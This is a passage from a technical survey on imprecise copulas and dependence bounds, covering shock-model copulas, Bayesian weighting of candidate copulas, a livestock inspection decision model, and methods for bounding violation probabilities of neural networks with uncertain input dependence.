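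$$C(u, v) = uv\,\min\!\left(\frac{\phi(u)}{u}, \frac{\psi(v)}{v}\right),$$

where $\phi(u)$ and $\psi(v)$ are the probabilities that each component survives its own shocks. This is Marshall's copula. If there are no shared shocks, $\phi(u) = u$ and $\psi(v) = v$, which gives the independence copula. If there are only shared shocks, both functions equal 1 and the copula is comonotone.

*Constructing copulas from shock models with imprecise distributions* (Omladič and Škulj, 2019) allows the distributions of the individual shock times $X$ and $Y$ to be p-boxes, and proves that the resulting bounds always form a coherent imprecise copula. An engineer who uses such a model therefore does not have to check whether any copula lies between the bounds.

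For example, suppose a shared shock occurs during a mission with probability 0.001, and each component's own shock occurs with probability between 0.005 and 0.015. Each component then fails with probability between 0.006 and 0.016. The probability that both fail, either from the shared shock or from both individual shocks, is between 0.00102 and 0.00123. The range is narrow because the shared shock causes most of the double failures, and its probability is fixed.

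The dependence and the marginals change together here. As individual shocks become more common, the shared shock accounts for a smaller share of failures, and the correlation between failures falls from 0.17 to 0.06. An engineer who recorded only the ranges of failure probabilities and correlations would lose this link and have to allow a failure probability of 0.016 together with a correlation of 0.17. The upper bound on the probability of a double failure would then be 0.0029 instead of 0.00123.

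Relying on a mechanism restricts the choice of marginals and copula. Omladič and Škulj point out that Marshall warned against inserting arbitrary marginals into the copula, because only some are compatible with the shocks. A shared event can also harm one component and help the other, which requires a different copula. For that case, they note that the lowest and highest values of the joint distribution do not represent the possible distributions well.

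### The copula behind a standard transformation

Engineers who specify only marginals and correlations and then use the Nataf transformation may not realise that they have chosen a Gaussian copula. Zhang and Shields (2020), in *On the quantification and efficient propagation of imprecise probabilities with copula dependence*, cite a 2009 analysis by Lebrun and Dutfoy on this point and explain that the Gaussian assumption is common because the more general Rosenblatt transformation needs conditional distributions that are often unavailable.

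This hidden choice matters for a redundant system. Suppose each of two components fails when its load exceeds the 99th percentile, and the two loads have a Kendall's tau of 0.5. The Gaussian copula gives a probability of 0.0027 that both fail, while the other copulas compared earlier give values from 0.0003 to 0.0071.

### Weighting candidate copulas by their probability

Zhang and Shields object to choosing a single best copula when data are scarce, because the analysis then ignores the possibility that the choice was wrong. Instead, they keep every plausible candidate and calculate how probable each one is given the data $d$. For candidate $M_j$, Bayes' rule gives

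$$\pi_j = \frac{p(d \mid M_j)\,p(M_j)}{\sum_k p(d \mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}.$$

Here $p(M_j)$ is the candidate's probability before seeing the data, and $p(d \mid M_j)$ is the probability density of the data under that candidate, averaged over its possible parameter values.

They tested how much data it takes to recognise a copula. They drew samples from a Frank copula with $\theta = 3$, which has a Kendall's tau of about 0.31. The Frank copula is another Archimedean family, and it has no tail dependence:

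$$C_{\text{Frank}}(u, v) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\left[1 + \frac{(e^{-\theta u} - 1)(e^{-\theta v} - 1)}{e^{-\theta} - 1}\right].$$

The candidates were the Gaussian, t, Clayton, Gumbel and Frank copulas, all with equal initial probabilities. With 10 observations no pattern was visible, and the method did not identify the Frank copula conclusively until it had 1,000. Until then, the candidates can give very different probabilities for the corners. With a tau of 0.5, for instance, the probability that both inputs exceed their 99th percentiles is 0.0005 under the Frank copula and 0.0059 under the Gumbel copula.

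The marginals are also uncertain, and a copula fitted to data depends on them because they convert the data into quantile levels. Zhang and Shields therefore draw many pairs of plausible marginals, then calculate the probabilities of the copulas separately for each pair. This can produce hundreds of thousands of candidate joint distributions, and simulating each one would take far too long when the model is slow to run.

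Their solution is to run the model on one sample and reweight it. The sample comes from a density $q$ chosen to be as close as possible to all the candidates, in the sense of minimising the expected squared difference. That density is the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. To estimate the failure probability under candidate $p_j$, the analyst uses the same $n$ runs and calculates

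$$\hat P_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p_j(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Adding another candidate requires new weights but no new runs. However, if a candidate makes up 2% of the average, its weights can be as large as 50, so a few runs can dominate its estimate. The estimates also have sampling error, which reweighting cannot eliminate. If the failure probability is about 0.001, a sample of 5,000 runs contains only about five failures.

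### What happens as the data accumulate

Zhang and Shields applied the method to a composite of glass fibres in polyester resin. The output is the stiffness of a thin layer, measured perpendicular to the fibres. The five inputs are the fibres' share of the volume and two elastic properties each for the fibres and the resin. To check the results, Zhang and Shields constructed a "true" distribution in which every input is normal with a standard deviation equal to 5% of its mean, and a Frank copula with $\theta = -10$ joins the two properties of each material. They then treated 20 observations from this distribution as the only available data.

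Zhang and Shields considered normal, gamma, lognormal and Weibull distributions as candidates for the marginals, and Gaussian, Clayton, Frank and Gumbel as candidates for the copula. They used 1,000 combinations of marginals and ran the simulation 5,000 times, which took about 28 hours of processor time. The result was a band of possible distribution functions for the stiffness, one for each candidate.

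With 20 observations, the band obtained by assuming independence contained the true curve, so the assumption seemed harmless. But it was considerably narrower than the band from the candidate copulas, which included uncertainty about the copula. As the number of observations increased to 5,000, the candidate-copula band narrowed around the true curve. The independence band narrowed around a wrong one, so more data made an analyst who assumed independence more confident without correcting the error.

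The comparison with a Gaussian copula is less convincing. Zhang and Shields report that the Gaussian analysis also converged to the wrong curve and attribute this to the assumed form of dependence. However, their Gaussian copula has a correlation of +0.8, whereas a Frank copula with $\theta = -10$ has negative dependence, with a Kendall's tau of about −0.67. A fair comparison would match this tau by using a Gaussian correlation of about −0.87. The experiment therefore mixes the effects of the wrong family and the wrong sign, and the wrong sign could explain most of the error.

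The candidates also included the true copula. Without it, the method would have converged on the closest candidate, and the band would again have narrowed around a wrong curve, though probably with a smaller error.

### Weights and bounds treat unlikely copulas differently

Averaging and bounding the same candidate copulas can lead to different conclusions. With a tau of 0.5, the probability that both components fail is 0.0003 under the Clayton copula, 0.0027 under the Gaussian, 0.0043 under the t and 0.0059 under the Gumbel. An analyst who considers the four equally probable and averages them gets 0.0033, while one who bounds them gets a range from 0.0003 to 0.0059. If new data reduce the probability of the Gumbel copula to 5%, it has little effect on the average, but the upper bound stays at 0.0059 until the analyst rules that copula out.

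Weights also depend on how the analyst lists the candidates. If t copulas with three, four and five degrees of freedom are listed separately, equal initial probabilities give the t family three times the weight of the Gumbel family. With little data, this can affect the average substantially. Adding copulas changes the bounds only if one of them is more extreme than those already listed.

Zhang and Shields avoid some of this problem by reporting the whole band of results rather than only the average, but neither approach covers a copula that is missing from the list. For example, the reversed Clayton copula has the same tau and gives 0.0071, which is above the upper bound. Bounds on the copula's values, such as those for an imprecise copula, cover every copula between them, whatever its family.

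### Uncertain marginals with one copula

Some methods allow for imprecise marginals but use a single copula. Zhang and Shields report that Coolen-Maturi, Coolen and Muhammad (2016) combine a parametric copula, estimated from data, with nonparametric predictive inference for the marginals. This inference assumes that the next observation is equally likely to fall into any of the intervals formed by the existing observations, including the two open-ended intervals at the extremes. With 99 observations, each of the 100 intervals has probability 0.01, and the method makes no assumption about where within an interval the next value will lie.

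The marginals then need no assumed form, but the probability that both inputs are extreme still depends on the copula. With 99 joint observations, the probability that both inputs exceed their largest observed values is the copula volume of the top corner cell. At a tau of 0.5, the Gumbel copula makes this volume more than twice as large as the Gaussian does, and the cell contains no observations to help choose between them.

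Gray, Forets and colleagues (2022) similarly build a multivariate p-box from marginal p-boxes and one copula, using Montes and colleagues' version of Sklar's theorem. The 2022 work is an early version of the method for differential equations that Gray and colleagues published in 2024.

An engineer who is unsure about the copula can reweight the same cells with several other copulas, but testing only the two ends of a parameter range does not guarantee a sound bound. For example, one cell may span the 60th to 70th percentiles of one input and the 80th to 90th of the other. Under a Gaussian copula, the probability of this cell is 0.010 at a correlation of 0, about 0.013 at 0.7, and 0 at 1, so it is highest between the two ends. An unsafe region can consist of many such cells.

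### How far dependence moved the results in one decision model

Iskandar compares eleven sets of dependence assumptions in a model of livestock inspection, in which an inspector tests some of the animals in an imported herd. Destroying an infected herd costs more than testing, and an outbreak after a missed infection costs the most. Iskandar describes the infection probability and the outbreak cost by p-boxes. The infection probability has a known median of 0.0016 and lies between 0.0002 and 0.0032. The outbreak cost has a known mean of 10 million and lies between 5 and 20 million. The sensitivity and specificity of the test have precise distributions.

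In every case, the lower bound is 0.308 million for the median loss and 0 for the probability of losing more than 3 million. The table gives the upper bounds. "Gaussian" means a specified Gaussian copula, and "unknown" means that the analysis optimises over every possible dependence.

| Scenario | Infection and outbreak cost | Sensitivity and specificity | Between the two pairs | Upper median loss, millions | Upper probability of a loss above 3 million |
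|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | independent | independent | independent | 2.912 | 0.477 |
| 2 | Gaussian | independent | independent | 2.856 | 0.464 |
| 3 | unknown | independent | independent | 3.024 | 0.502 |
| 4 | independent | Gaussian | independent | 2.912 | 0.475 |
| 5 | independent | unknown | independent | 2.940 | 0.475 |
| 6 | Gaussian | Gaussian | independent | 2.884 | 0.463 |
| 7 | Gaussian | unknown | independent | 2.884 | 0.462 |
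| 8 | unknown | Gaussian | independent | 3.024 | 0.500 |
| 9 | unknown | unknown | independent | 2.968 | 0.500 |
| 10 | independent | Gaussian | unknown | 3.080 | 0.525 |
| 11 | Gaussian | Gaussian | Gaussian | 2.912 | 0.477 |

Iskandar concludes that dependence materially affected the bounds, but the effect is modest compared with that of the marginals. Under independence, the median loss ranges from 0.308 to 2.912 million, an interval 94% as wide as the widest. In the pressure tank, by contrast, each failure probability was known to within a factor of three, and unknown dependence multiplied the upper limit by almost five.

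Some of the differences in the table are also numerical errors. Scenario 9 allows every dependence that scenario 8 allows and more, so its true upper bound cannot be lower, but its upper median is 2.968, against 3.024 for scenario 8. That gap is a quarter of the spread between all the scenarios. Iskandar also calculated a median for each scenario using precise distributions throughout. Scenarios 6 to 9 use the same precise assumptions, but their medians range from 1.378 to 1.432 million, so random sampling alone produces differences of about 0.05 million.

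The increase in scenario 10 is probably real, because it is the largest in both columns. It could affect a decision, since a loss above 3 million might be more likely than not in this scenario. Even this scenario does not assume complete ignorance about the dependence, because it still fixes the dependence within each pair.

### A best-fitting copula or bounds

Bounds alone may be too wide to support a decision. For the pressure tank with unknown dependence, the probability of meeting the requirement is bounded only by 0 and 1, which gives no information. Evidence about the dependence may not narrow the bounds either. For example, knowing that Kendall's tau is 0.5 leaves the range for the probability of a joint exceedance unchanged, even though most copulas fitted to such data would give values well inside it. From this point of view, fitting a copula at least uses the data, and a goodness-of-fit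 test can reject a bad choice.

Those who prefer bounds can reply that the width of the bounds is itself informative. The tank met its requirement only because the analysis assumed that the pressure switch fails independently of the other components, and the bounds show that this is the assumption that needs evidence. Whatever the rest of the dependence looks like, the system stays below 100 failures per million as long as no more than 39% of pressure-switch failures coincide with a failure of one of the other three components. An engineer can investigate that without a complete copula, by looking for shared wiring, suppliers or maintenance.

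A single fitted copula can give one precise answer where the data allow several. Iskandar warns that a single joint model can create a misleading impression of precision, and in the experiment by Zhang and Shields even 100 observations were too few to identify the family conclusively. Analysts can instead fit several copulas, which takes little extra computation with reweighting. This works well for the middle of the distribution, where the candidates largely agree and the data can correct them. It works less well for rare failures, because the result depends on a corner of the distribution with few or no observations and on which families the analyst thought to include.

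Wide bounds can still support some decisions. Iskandar describes several decision rules. One is to prefer an option if its worst expected result is better than the alternative's best. Another is to choose the option with the best worst case. For a safety requirement, only the upper bound matters, so a failure probability between 0 and 0.01 is acceptable if the limit is 0.02.

Iskandar gives no firm guidance on choosing between a copula and bounds, but suggests matching the method to the evidence: a Gaussian or vine copula if pairwise correlations are known, a t or Archimedean copula if there is evidence about the tails, and bounds if no dependence model is defensible. For a safety requirement, it makes sense to start with bounds. If the system passes with the dependence unknown, the engineer does not need to choose a copula. If it fails, the engineer can add one defensible restriction at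 a time and report which of them made the system pass.

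## Propagating imprecise copulas through a network

In June 2026, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot published a method that propagates uncertain marginals and an uncertain copula through a neural network layer by layer. Its bounds on the violation probability are sound, but they can be very loose because the method does not retain the probability of each slice of an input. A linear programme over the input cells retains these probabilities, and its bounds are never wider than the method's when the marginals are exact and both use the same cells.

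### Marginals whose masses are ranges

The method describes each input by an interval belief structure (IBS), a DSI whose masses are ranges. It needs ranges even when the input marginals are exact, because an uncertain copula makes the probability of each input cell uncertain, and those cells supply the focal elements of the neurons in the next layer.

Suppose a sensor reading has three focal elements:

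| Focal element | Mass as stated | Mass after normalization | Quantile level at upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| [1, 2] | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| [2, 3] | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 |

The masses must add up to 1, which rules out part of the middle range. The other two elements have at most 0.5 between them, so the middle one has at least 0.5. They also have at least 0.3, so it has at most 0.7. Normalization makes this correction for every element:

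$$\underline{m}_i' = \max\Big(\underline{m}_i,\ 1 - \sum_{j \ne i} \overline{m}_j\Big), \qquad \overline{m}_i' = \min\Big(\overline{m}_i,\ 1 - \sum_{j \ne i} \underline{m}_j\Big).$$

The quantile level at the boundary between two elements is the total mass below it, so it is also a range. The middle element starts at a level between 0.2 and 0.3 and ends at a level between 0.8 and 0.9. It therefore always covers the inner interval [0.3, 0.8] and stays within the outer interval [0.2, 0.9]. With several inputs, the inner intervals form each cell's inner box and the outer intervals form its outer box. If the ends of any inner interval cross, the inner box is empty and the cell's lower bound is 0.

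### Mixed volumes

The cell's probability is at least the copula volume of its inner box and at most that of its outer box. The copula is uncertain too, so the method takes the less favourable of its two bounds at each corner. For a box $R$ with bottom left corner $a$, top right corner $c$ and other corners $b$ and $d$, the lower and upper mixed volumes are

$$\underline{V}(R) = \underline{C}(a) + \underline{C}(c) - \overline{C}(b) - \overline{C}(d), \qquad \overline{V}(R) = \overline{C}(a) + \overline{C}(c) - \underline{C}(b) - \underline{C}(d).$$

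The method applies the first formula to the inner box and the second to the outer box. For a single box, the upper mixed volume is the quantity $L(R)$ that Omladič and Stopar used to test whether any copula lies between a pair of bounds.

For example, suppose that two sensors both have the IBS in the table and that their dependence is positive at every level, so the copula lies between $uv$ and $\min(u, v)$. For the cell where both readings are in [1, 2], the lower mixed volume is 0.09 + 0.64 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.13, and the upper one is 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.18 − 0.18 = 0.74. Both bounds are sound, but the upper one is loose, because the cell cannot have more mass than the element [1, 2] of either sensor, which is at most 0.7.

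### Three slices and no knowledge of dependence

This excess can be much larger. Suppose two inputs have exact marginals, each divided into three slices of probability 1/3, and the analyst knows nothing about their dependence. The copula bounds are then $W$ and $M$. The four corners of the middle cell are at levels 1/3 and 2/3:

| Corner | Sign in the volume | $W$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3) | + | 0 | 1/3 |
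| (2/3, 2/3) | + | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (1/3, 2/3) | − | 0 | 1/3 |
| (2/3, 1/3) | − | 0 | 1/3 |

The lower mixed volume is 0 + 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −1/3, and the upper one is 1/3 + 2/3 − 0 − 0 = 1. The true mass is between 0 and 1/3, since the cell is part of a slice with mass 1/3. The same calculation for all nine cells gives:

| | $x_2$ low | $x_2$ middle | $x_2$ high |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ low | 0 to 1/3 | −1/3 to 1/3 | 0 to 1/3 |
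| $x_1$ middle | −1/3 to 1/3 | −1/3 to 1 | −1/3 to 1/3 |
| $x_1$ high | 0 to 1/3 | −1/3 to 1/3 | 0 to 1/3 |

An analyst can replace the negative values with 0, because a probability is never negative. But normalization does not lower the middle cell's upper value, because the lower values of the other eight cells are all 0, and subtracting them from 1 leaves 1.

The linear programme over cells gives the right answer because its constraints, which Iskandar calls marginal-preservation constraints, require the masses of the cells in each slice to add up to the slice's mass. The three cells in the middle row have a total mass of 1/3, so the middle cell has a mass of at most 1/3. If the network violates its property exactly when both inputs are in their middle slices, the programme bounds the violation probability between 0 and 1/3, while the mixed volumes bound it between 0 and 1.

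### Adding up cells

In the same grid, the middle row is a box with volume exactly 1/3. The upper mixed volumes of its three cells add to 5/3, and the lower ones to −1. The upper mixed volume is therefore sub-additive (its value for a box is at most the sum of its values for the cells), and the lower one is super-additive. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues appear to swap these two terms.

The general reason is that neighbouring boxes share corners. A shared corner has a plus sign in one box and a minus sign in the other, so it cancels out of the combined box. When the analyst adds the boxes' separate upper mixed volumes, the shared corner contributes the upper copula bound with a plus sign and the lower bound with a minus sign, so the sum includes the gap between them. Omladič and Stopar use this argument for collections of boxes in an inequality in their proof.

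The method is still sound despite the mistake, since each cell's bounds hold separately and so do their sums. But because of sub-additivity, finer slices can make the bounds worse. With two slices per input and unknown dependence, the probability that both inputs are below their medians is at most 0.5. If the analyst halves every slice, the same region splits into four cells with upper mixed volumes of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. These sum to 1.5, which is capped at 1, so the upper bound rises from 0.5 to 1.

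Narrower copula bounds reduce this effect without removing it. With Gaussian copulas of correlation 0.2 and 0.6 as the bounds and 100 slices per input, the cell just above both medians has an upper mixed volume of 0.14, although a single slice has a mass of only 0.01. Adding slices barely changes this volume, because it is about twice the gap between the two copulas at that point. A precise copula has no such gap, so refining the slices does not have this drawback.

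### The affine step

As with a precise copula, the affine step uses interval arithmetic and an index map, but it gives each new focal element its cell's mass bounds instead of a single mass. The affine step does not preserve normalization, so each neuron's IBS then needs normalizing again.

The method also needs copula bounds for the new layer. At each grid point of the new layer, let $I$ be the set of input cells whose element numbers do not exceed the point's. If cell $J$ has a mass between $\underline{m}_J$ and $\overline{m}_J$, the rebuilt bounds are

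$$\underline{C}' = \max\Big(\sum_{J \in I} \underline{m}_J,\ 1 - \sum_{J \notin I} \overline{m}_J\Big), \qquad \overline{C}' = \min\Big(\sum_{J \in I} \overline{m}_J,\ 1 - \sum_{J \notin I} \underline{m}_J\Big).$$

These are the smallest and largest totals for the cells in $I$, given the range for each cell and a total mass of 1. They do not use the masses of the original slices.

In the first layer of the small network, for example, with two slices per input, the four input cells map to the output cells (2, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (3, 4). If the dependence is unknown, each has a mass between 0 and 0.5. The first two come from the lower half of $x_1$, so together they have a mass of exactly 0.5. But at grid point (2, 2), which covers these two cells, the formulas give a range from 0 to 1.

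The next layer starts from the rebuilt bounds, so it inherits this loss. No input cell maps to output cell (2, 2), so its true mass is 0. But its upper mixed volume is the sum of the upper bounds at (2, 2) and (1, 1) minus the lower bounds at (1, 2) and (2, 1), which is 1 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 1. An implementation could avoid this particular error by keeping a list of the cells the network can reach and setting the mass of every other cell to 0.

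Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues describe the rebuilt pair as a coherent discrete imprecise copula. Taken literally, this conflicts with the definition, which requires the two bounds to be equal along the edges of the grid. In the example, the edge point for the two lowest elements of the first neuron also covers just the first two cells, so its bounds are 0 and 1. It is safer to treat the pair as bounds on the total mass of numbered cells. These bounds are sound if the next layer looks them up by number.

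### The activation step

Strictly increasing activations work as in the precise version. For a ReLU, the method again merges every focal element whose lower end is at or below 0, but the merged element now has a mass range, from the belief that the neuron's input is at or below 0 to the plausibility of that event.

With three slices per input in the small network, $x_1 - x_2$ has nine focal elements. Seven of them have a lower end below 0 and are merged into [0, 5/3]. The other two are [1/3, 7/3] and [1, 3]. If the inputs are independent, each of the nine elements has mass 1/9. Only two of the seven lie entirely below 0, so the merged element starts with a mass between 2/9 and 7/9. Normalization then narrows this to exactly 7/9, because the two unmerged elements have mass 1/9 each.

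If the dependence is unknown, the merged element starts with a mass between 0 and 1, and the other two have a mass of at most 1/3 each. Normalization therefore raises the merged element's lower bound only to 1/3. The true lower bound is 2/3, because the other two elements both come from the top slice of $x_1$ and so have a combined mass of at most 1/3.

### Reading the property

After the last layer, the analyst writes the property $Hy \le w$ as $z \le 0$, where $z = Hy - w$, and computes $z$ with one more affine step. For a single inequality, the IBS of $z$ then gives the bounds. Suppose it is:

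| Range of $z$ | Mass | Does the output satisfy the property? |
|---|---|---|
| [−3, −1] | 0.5 to 0.8 | yes |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.1 to 0.3 | undecided |
| [0.2, 2] | 0.1 to 0.2 | no |

The probability of satisfying the property is at least 0.5, the lowest mass of the first element. It is at most 0.9, because the third element has a mass of at least 0.1. The violation probability is therefore between 0.1 and 0.5.

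For a property with several inequalities, the method uses the copula bounds of the last layer to bound the joint probability that all of them hold. One reason for carrying a copula through the network is that separate bounds for each inequality would have to be combined with Fréchet inequalities, which would discard the available information about how the outputs vary together.

### What is proved and what is untested

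Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues prove that each step encloses all the distributions that the imprecise inputs allow. They do not prove that the enclosure is tight, and they state that it may not be for the affine step.

The proof assumes that at least one copula lies within the input bounds. Every upper mixed volume is then non-negative, since it is at least the volume under that copula. However, non-negative upper volumes do not guarantee that such a copula exists, as Omladič and Stopar's counterexample proves, so an implementation that checked only for negative upper volumes could return bounds on an empty set of distributions.

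Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues also leave open whether the rebuilt bounds stay coherent when extended from the grid to the whole unit square. Omladič and Stopar proved that bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points, turns a copula on a grid into a copula on the square. So if a copula lies between two bounds on the grid, a copula also lies between their interpolations. The interpolated bounds may still be looser than necessary between grid points. Košir and colleagues proved that a particular extension preserves self-duality, a relation between the lower and upper bounds, for the dense alternating sign matrices described earlier. They believe this is the first general result on which properties an extension preserves. These questions don't affect the network method as long as it evaluates the bounds only at grid points.

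The larger uncertainty is whether the method is usable in practice. The paper includes no implementation or benchmark and leaves both to future work. According to the paper, better rules for merging focal elements will probably be needed too, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer and the number of focal elements. With two neurons per layer and ten slices per input, each neuron has 100 focal elements after the first affine step, 10,000 after the second and 100 million after the third, unless merging removes some.

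Wider networks become intractable much sooner. The rocket-landing controller has nine inputs and 20 neurons per hidden layer. With only two slices per input, each neuron in the first hidden layer would have 512 focal elements, and the layer's grid would have about $10^{54}$ cells. Merging the focal elements down to two per neuron would still leave about a million cells, each with about a million corners.

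As of October 2026, neither an implementation nor a version that uses zonotopes appears to have been published. Goubault and colleagues listed imprecise copulas and zonotopes as separate extensions of the precise method in their January seminar talk, and the June paper covers only the first.

### The linear programme on input cells

An analyst with partial knowledge of the dependence can add it as constraints to the linear programme over input cells, instead of updating the copula at every layer. In *Arithmetic on Random Variables*, Zhang and Berleant (2005) tried several kinds of such constraints when computing the sum of two random variables.

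In their example, $X$ lies in [0, 1], [3, 4] or [5, 6] with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and $Y$ lies in [0, 1] or [3, 4] with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. If the dependence is unknown, the probability that $X + Y$ is at most 5.5 is between 0.2 and 0.6. If the analyst also knows that both variables are in [0, 1] with probability 0.16, this leaves 0.24 for the other two cells with $Y$ in [0, 1], and the upper bound falls to 0.44.

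Translating a fact into constraints can lose information. Zhang and Berleant also consider an analyst who knows that the sum is at most 5 with probability 0.5. The cells entirely within that range then have a total mass of at most 0.5, and the cells that overlap it have a total mass of at least 0.5. With these two constraints, the programme gives a lower bound of 0.2 for the probability that the sum is at most 5.5, although the original fact implies at least 0.5. Zhang and Berleant acknowledge that the constraints are weaker than the fact. An analyst who has measured how often a network's output stays below some value should therefore compare the programme's bounds with the measurement directly.

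A constraint can also be too strong, excluding the true distribution and making the bounds unsound. This could happen with a constraint suggested by Zhang and Berleant, that if the joint density has a single peak, the cell containing the peak has at least as much mass as any other cell of the same size. For example, a one-dimensional density that increases linearly on [0, 1.1] and is zero elsewhere has its peak in [1, 2] but 83% of its mass in [0, 1].

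With exact marginals and the same slices, the linear programme never gives wider bounds than the layer-by-layer method, as long as it includes the copula bounds at the grid points. This is because any masses that satisfy its constraints also lie within the mixed-volume ranges, and propagating one input cell through the whole network, even with plain interval arithmetic, gives an output range no wider than those the layer-by-layer method produces after merging. If the marginals are uncertain, the analyst can add the mixed-volume ranges to the programme as constraints, so that its bounds are still never wider.

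The programme is large, but its size depends on the inputs, not the network's width or depth. For the rocket-landing controller, Goubault and colleagues propagated about 1.8 million input cells as zonotopes in 69 to 84 seconds per property. The corresponding programme would have 1.8 million unknowns and 68 slice constraints. Copula bounds at every grid point could add millions more constraints, so it would make sense to start with a few points near the unsafe region.

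Choosing the slices automatically can also reduce the number of cells. For one ACAS Xu network, Goubault and colleagues used an algorithm that refines the inputs that most influence the result. It stopped at about 385,000 cells with an upper bound of 0.028 after 112 seconds, whereas 600,000 cells chosen by hand gave a tighter bound of 0.020 in 46 seconds.

### Repeating a precise analysis over a range of parameters

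An analyst who trusts a copula family but not its parameter can repeat a precise analysis for many parameter values and report the lowest and highest results. This is easy to implement with existing tools. The coupled-DSI analysis of Goubault and colleagues takes about four seconds on the small network with normal inputs and 1,000 slices per input, so repeating it for 41 correlations would take under three minutes.

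The results are sound only for the copula parameter values tested, because the violation probability could be higher between two of them. If a violation means that both inputs exceed fixed limits, its probability rises with the correlation of a Gaussian copula, so testing the two ends of the correlation range is enough. Other events require a bound on how fast the probability can change with the correlation.

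For two inputs with a Gaussian copula, such a limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If $P(r)$ is the probability of any fixed event in terms of the quantile levels, then

$$\left|\arcsin\sqrt{P(r')} - \arcsin\sqrt{P(r)}\right| \le \frac{|r' - r|}{2}\,\max_s \frac{\sqrt{1 + s^2}}{1 - s^2},$$

where $s$ ranges over the correlations between $r$ and $r'$. The fraction on the right is the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the joint density changes with the correlation.

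Suppose the correlation is between 0.2 and 0.6 and the analyst tries 41 values, 0.01 apart. Every correlation in the range is within 0.005 of one of these values, so the right-hand side is at most 0.0046. If the largest upper bound among the 41 results is 0.001, the violation probability is at most 0.0013 for every correlation in the range. The sweep is therefore sound, at least for this family, if a small allowance is added to the largest bound.

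The sweep becomes impractical when there are many parameters. Five inputs have ten pairwise correlations, and trying 41 values of each gives about $10^{16}$ combinations. The sweep also misses copulas outside the chosen family, such as the rearranged copula in the earlier example with the output $|x_1 - x_2|$.

### Choosing between them

| Option | What the analyst must accept | Tightness | Cost |
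|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise propagation | copula bounds that at least one copula fits | can be so loose that it gives no information | exponential in neurons per layer and focal elements |
| Linear programme on input cells | the same bounds, or any other linear constraints | with exact marginals, never wider than imprecise propagation on the same cells | grows with the number of input cells |
| Parameter sweep | a copula family and a parameter range | tight within the family | one analysis per value, too many for several parameters |

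For a network with few inputs, the linear programme is the best choice unless the analyst has good reason to trust a particular copula family. Imprecise propagation must process every input cell in its first affine step, so it does not avoid the linear programme's main computational burden.

Imprecise propagation gives a joint description of all the outputs in one pass, which Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues hope to use for interpretability and sensitivity analysis. Each new question about the outputs requires only solving the linear programme again, because the output range of each cell stays the same.
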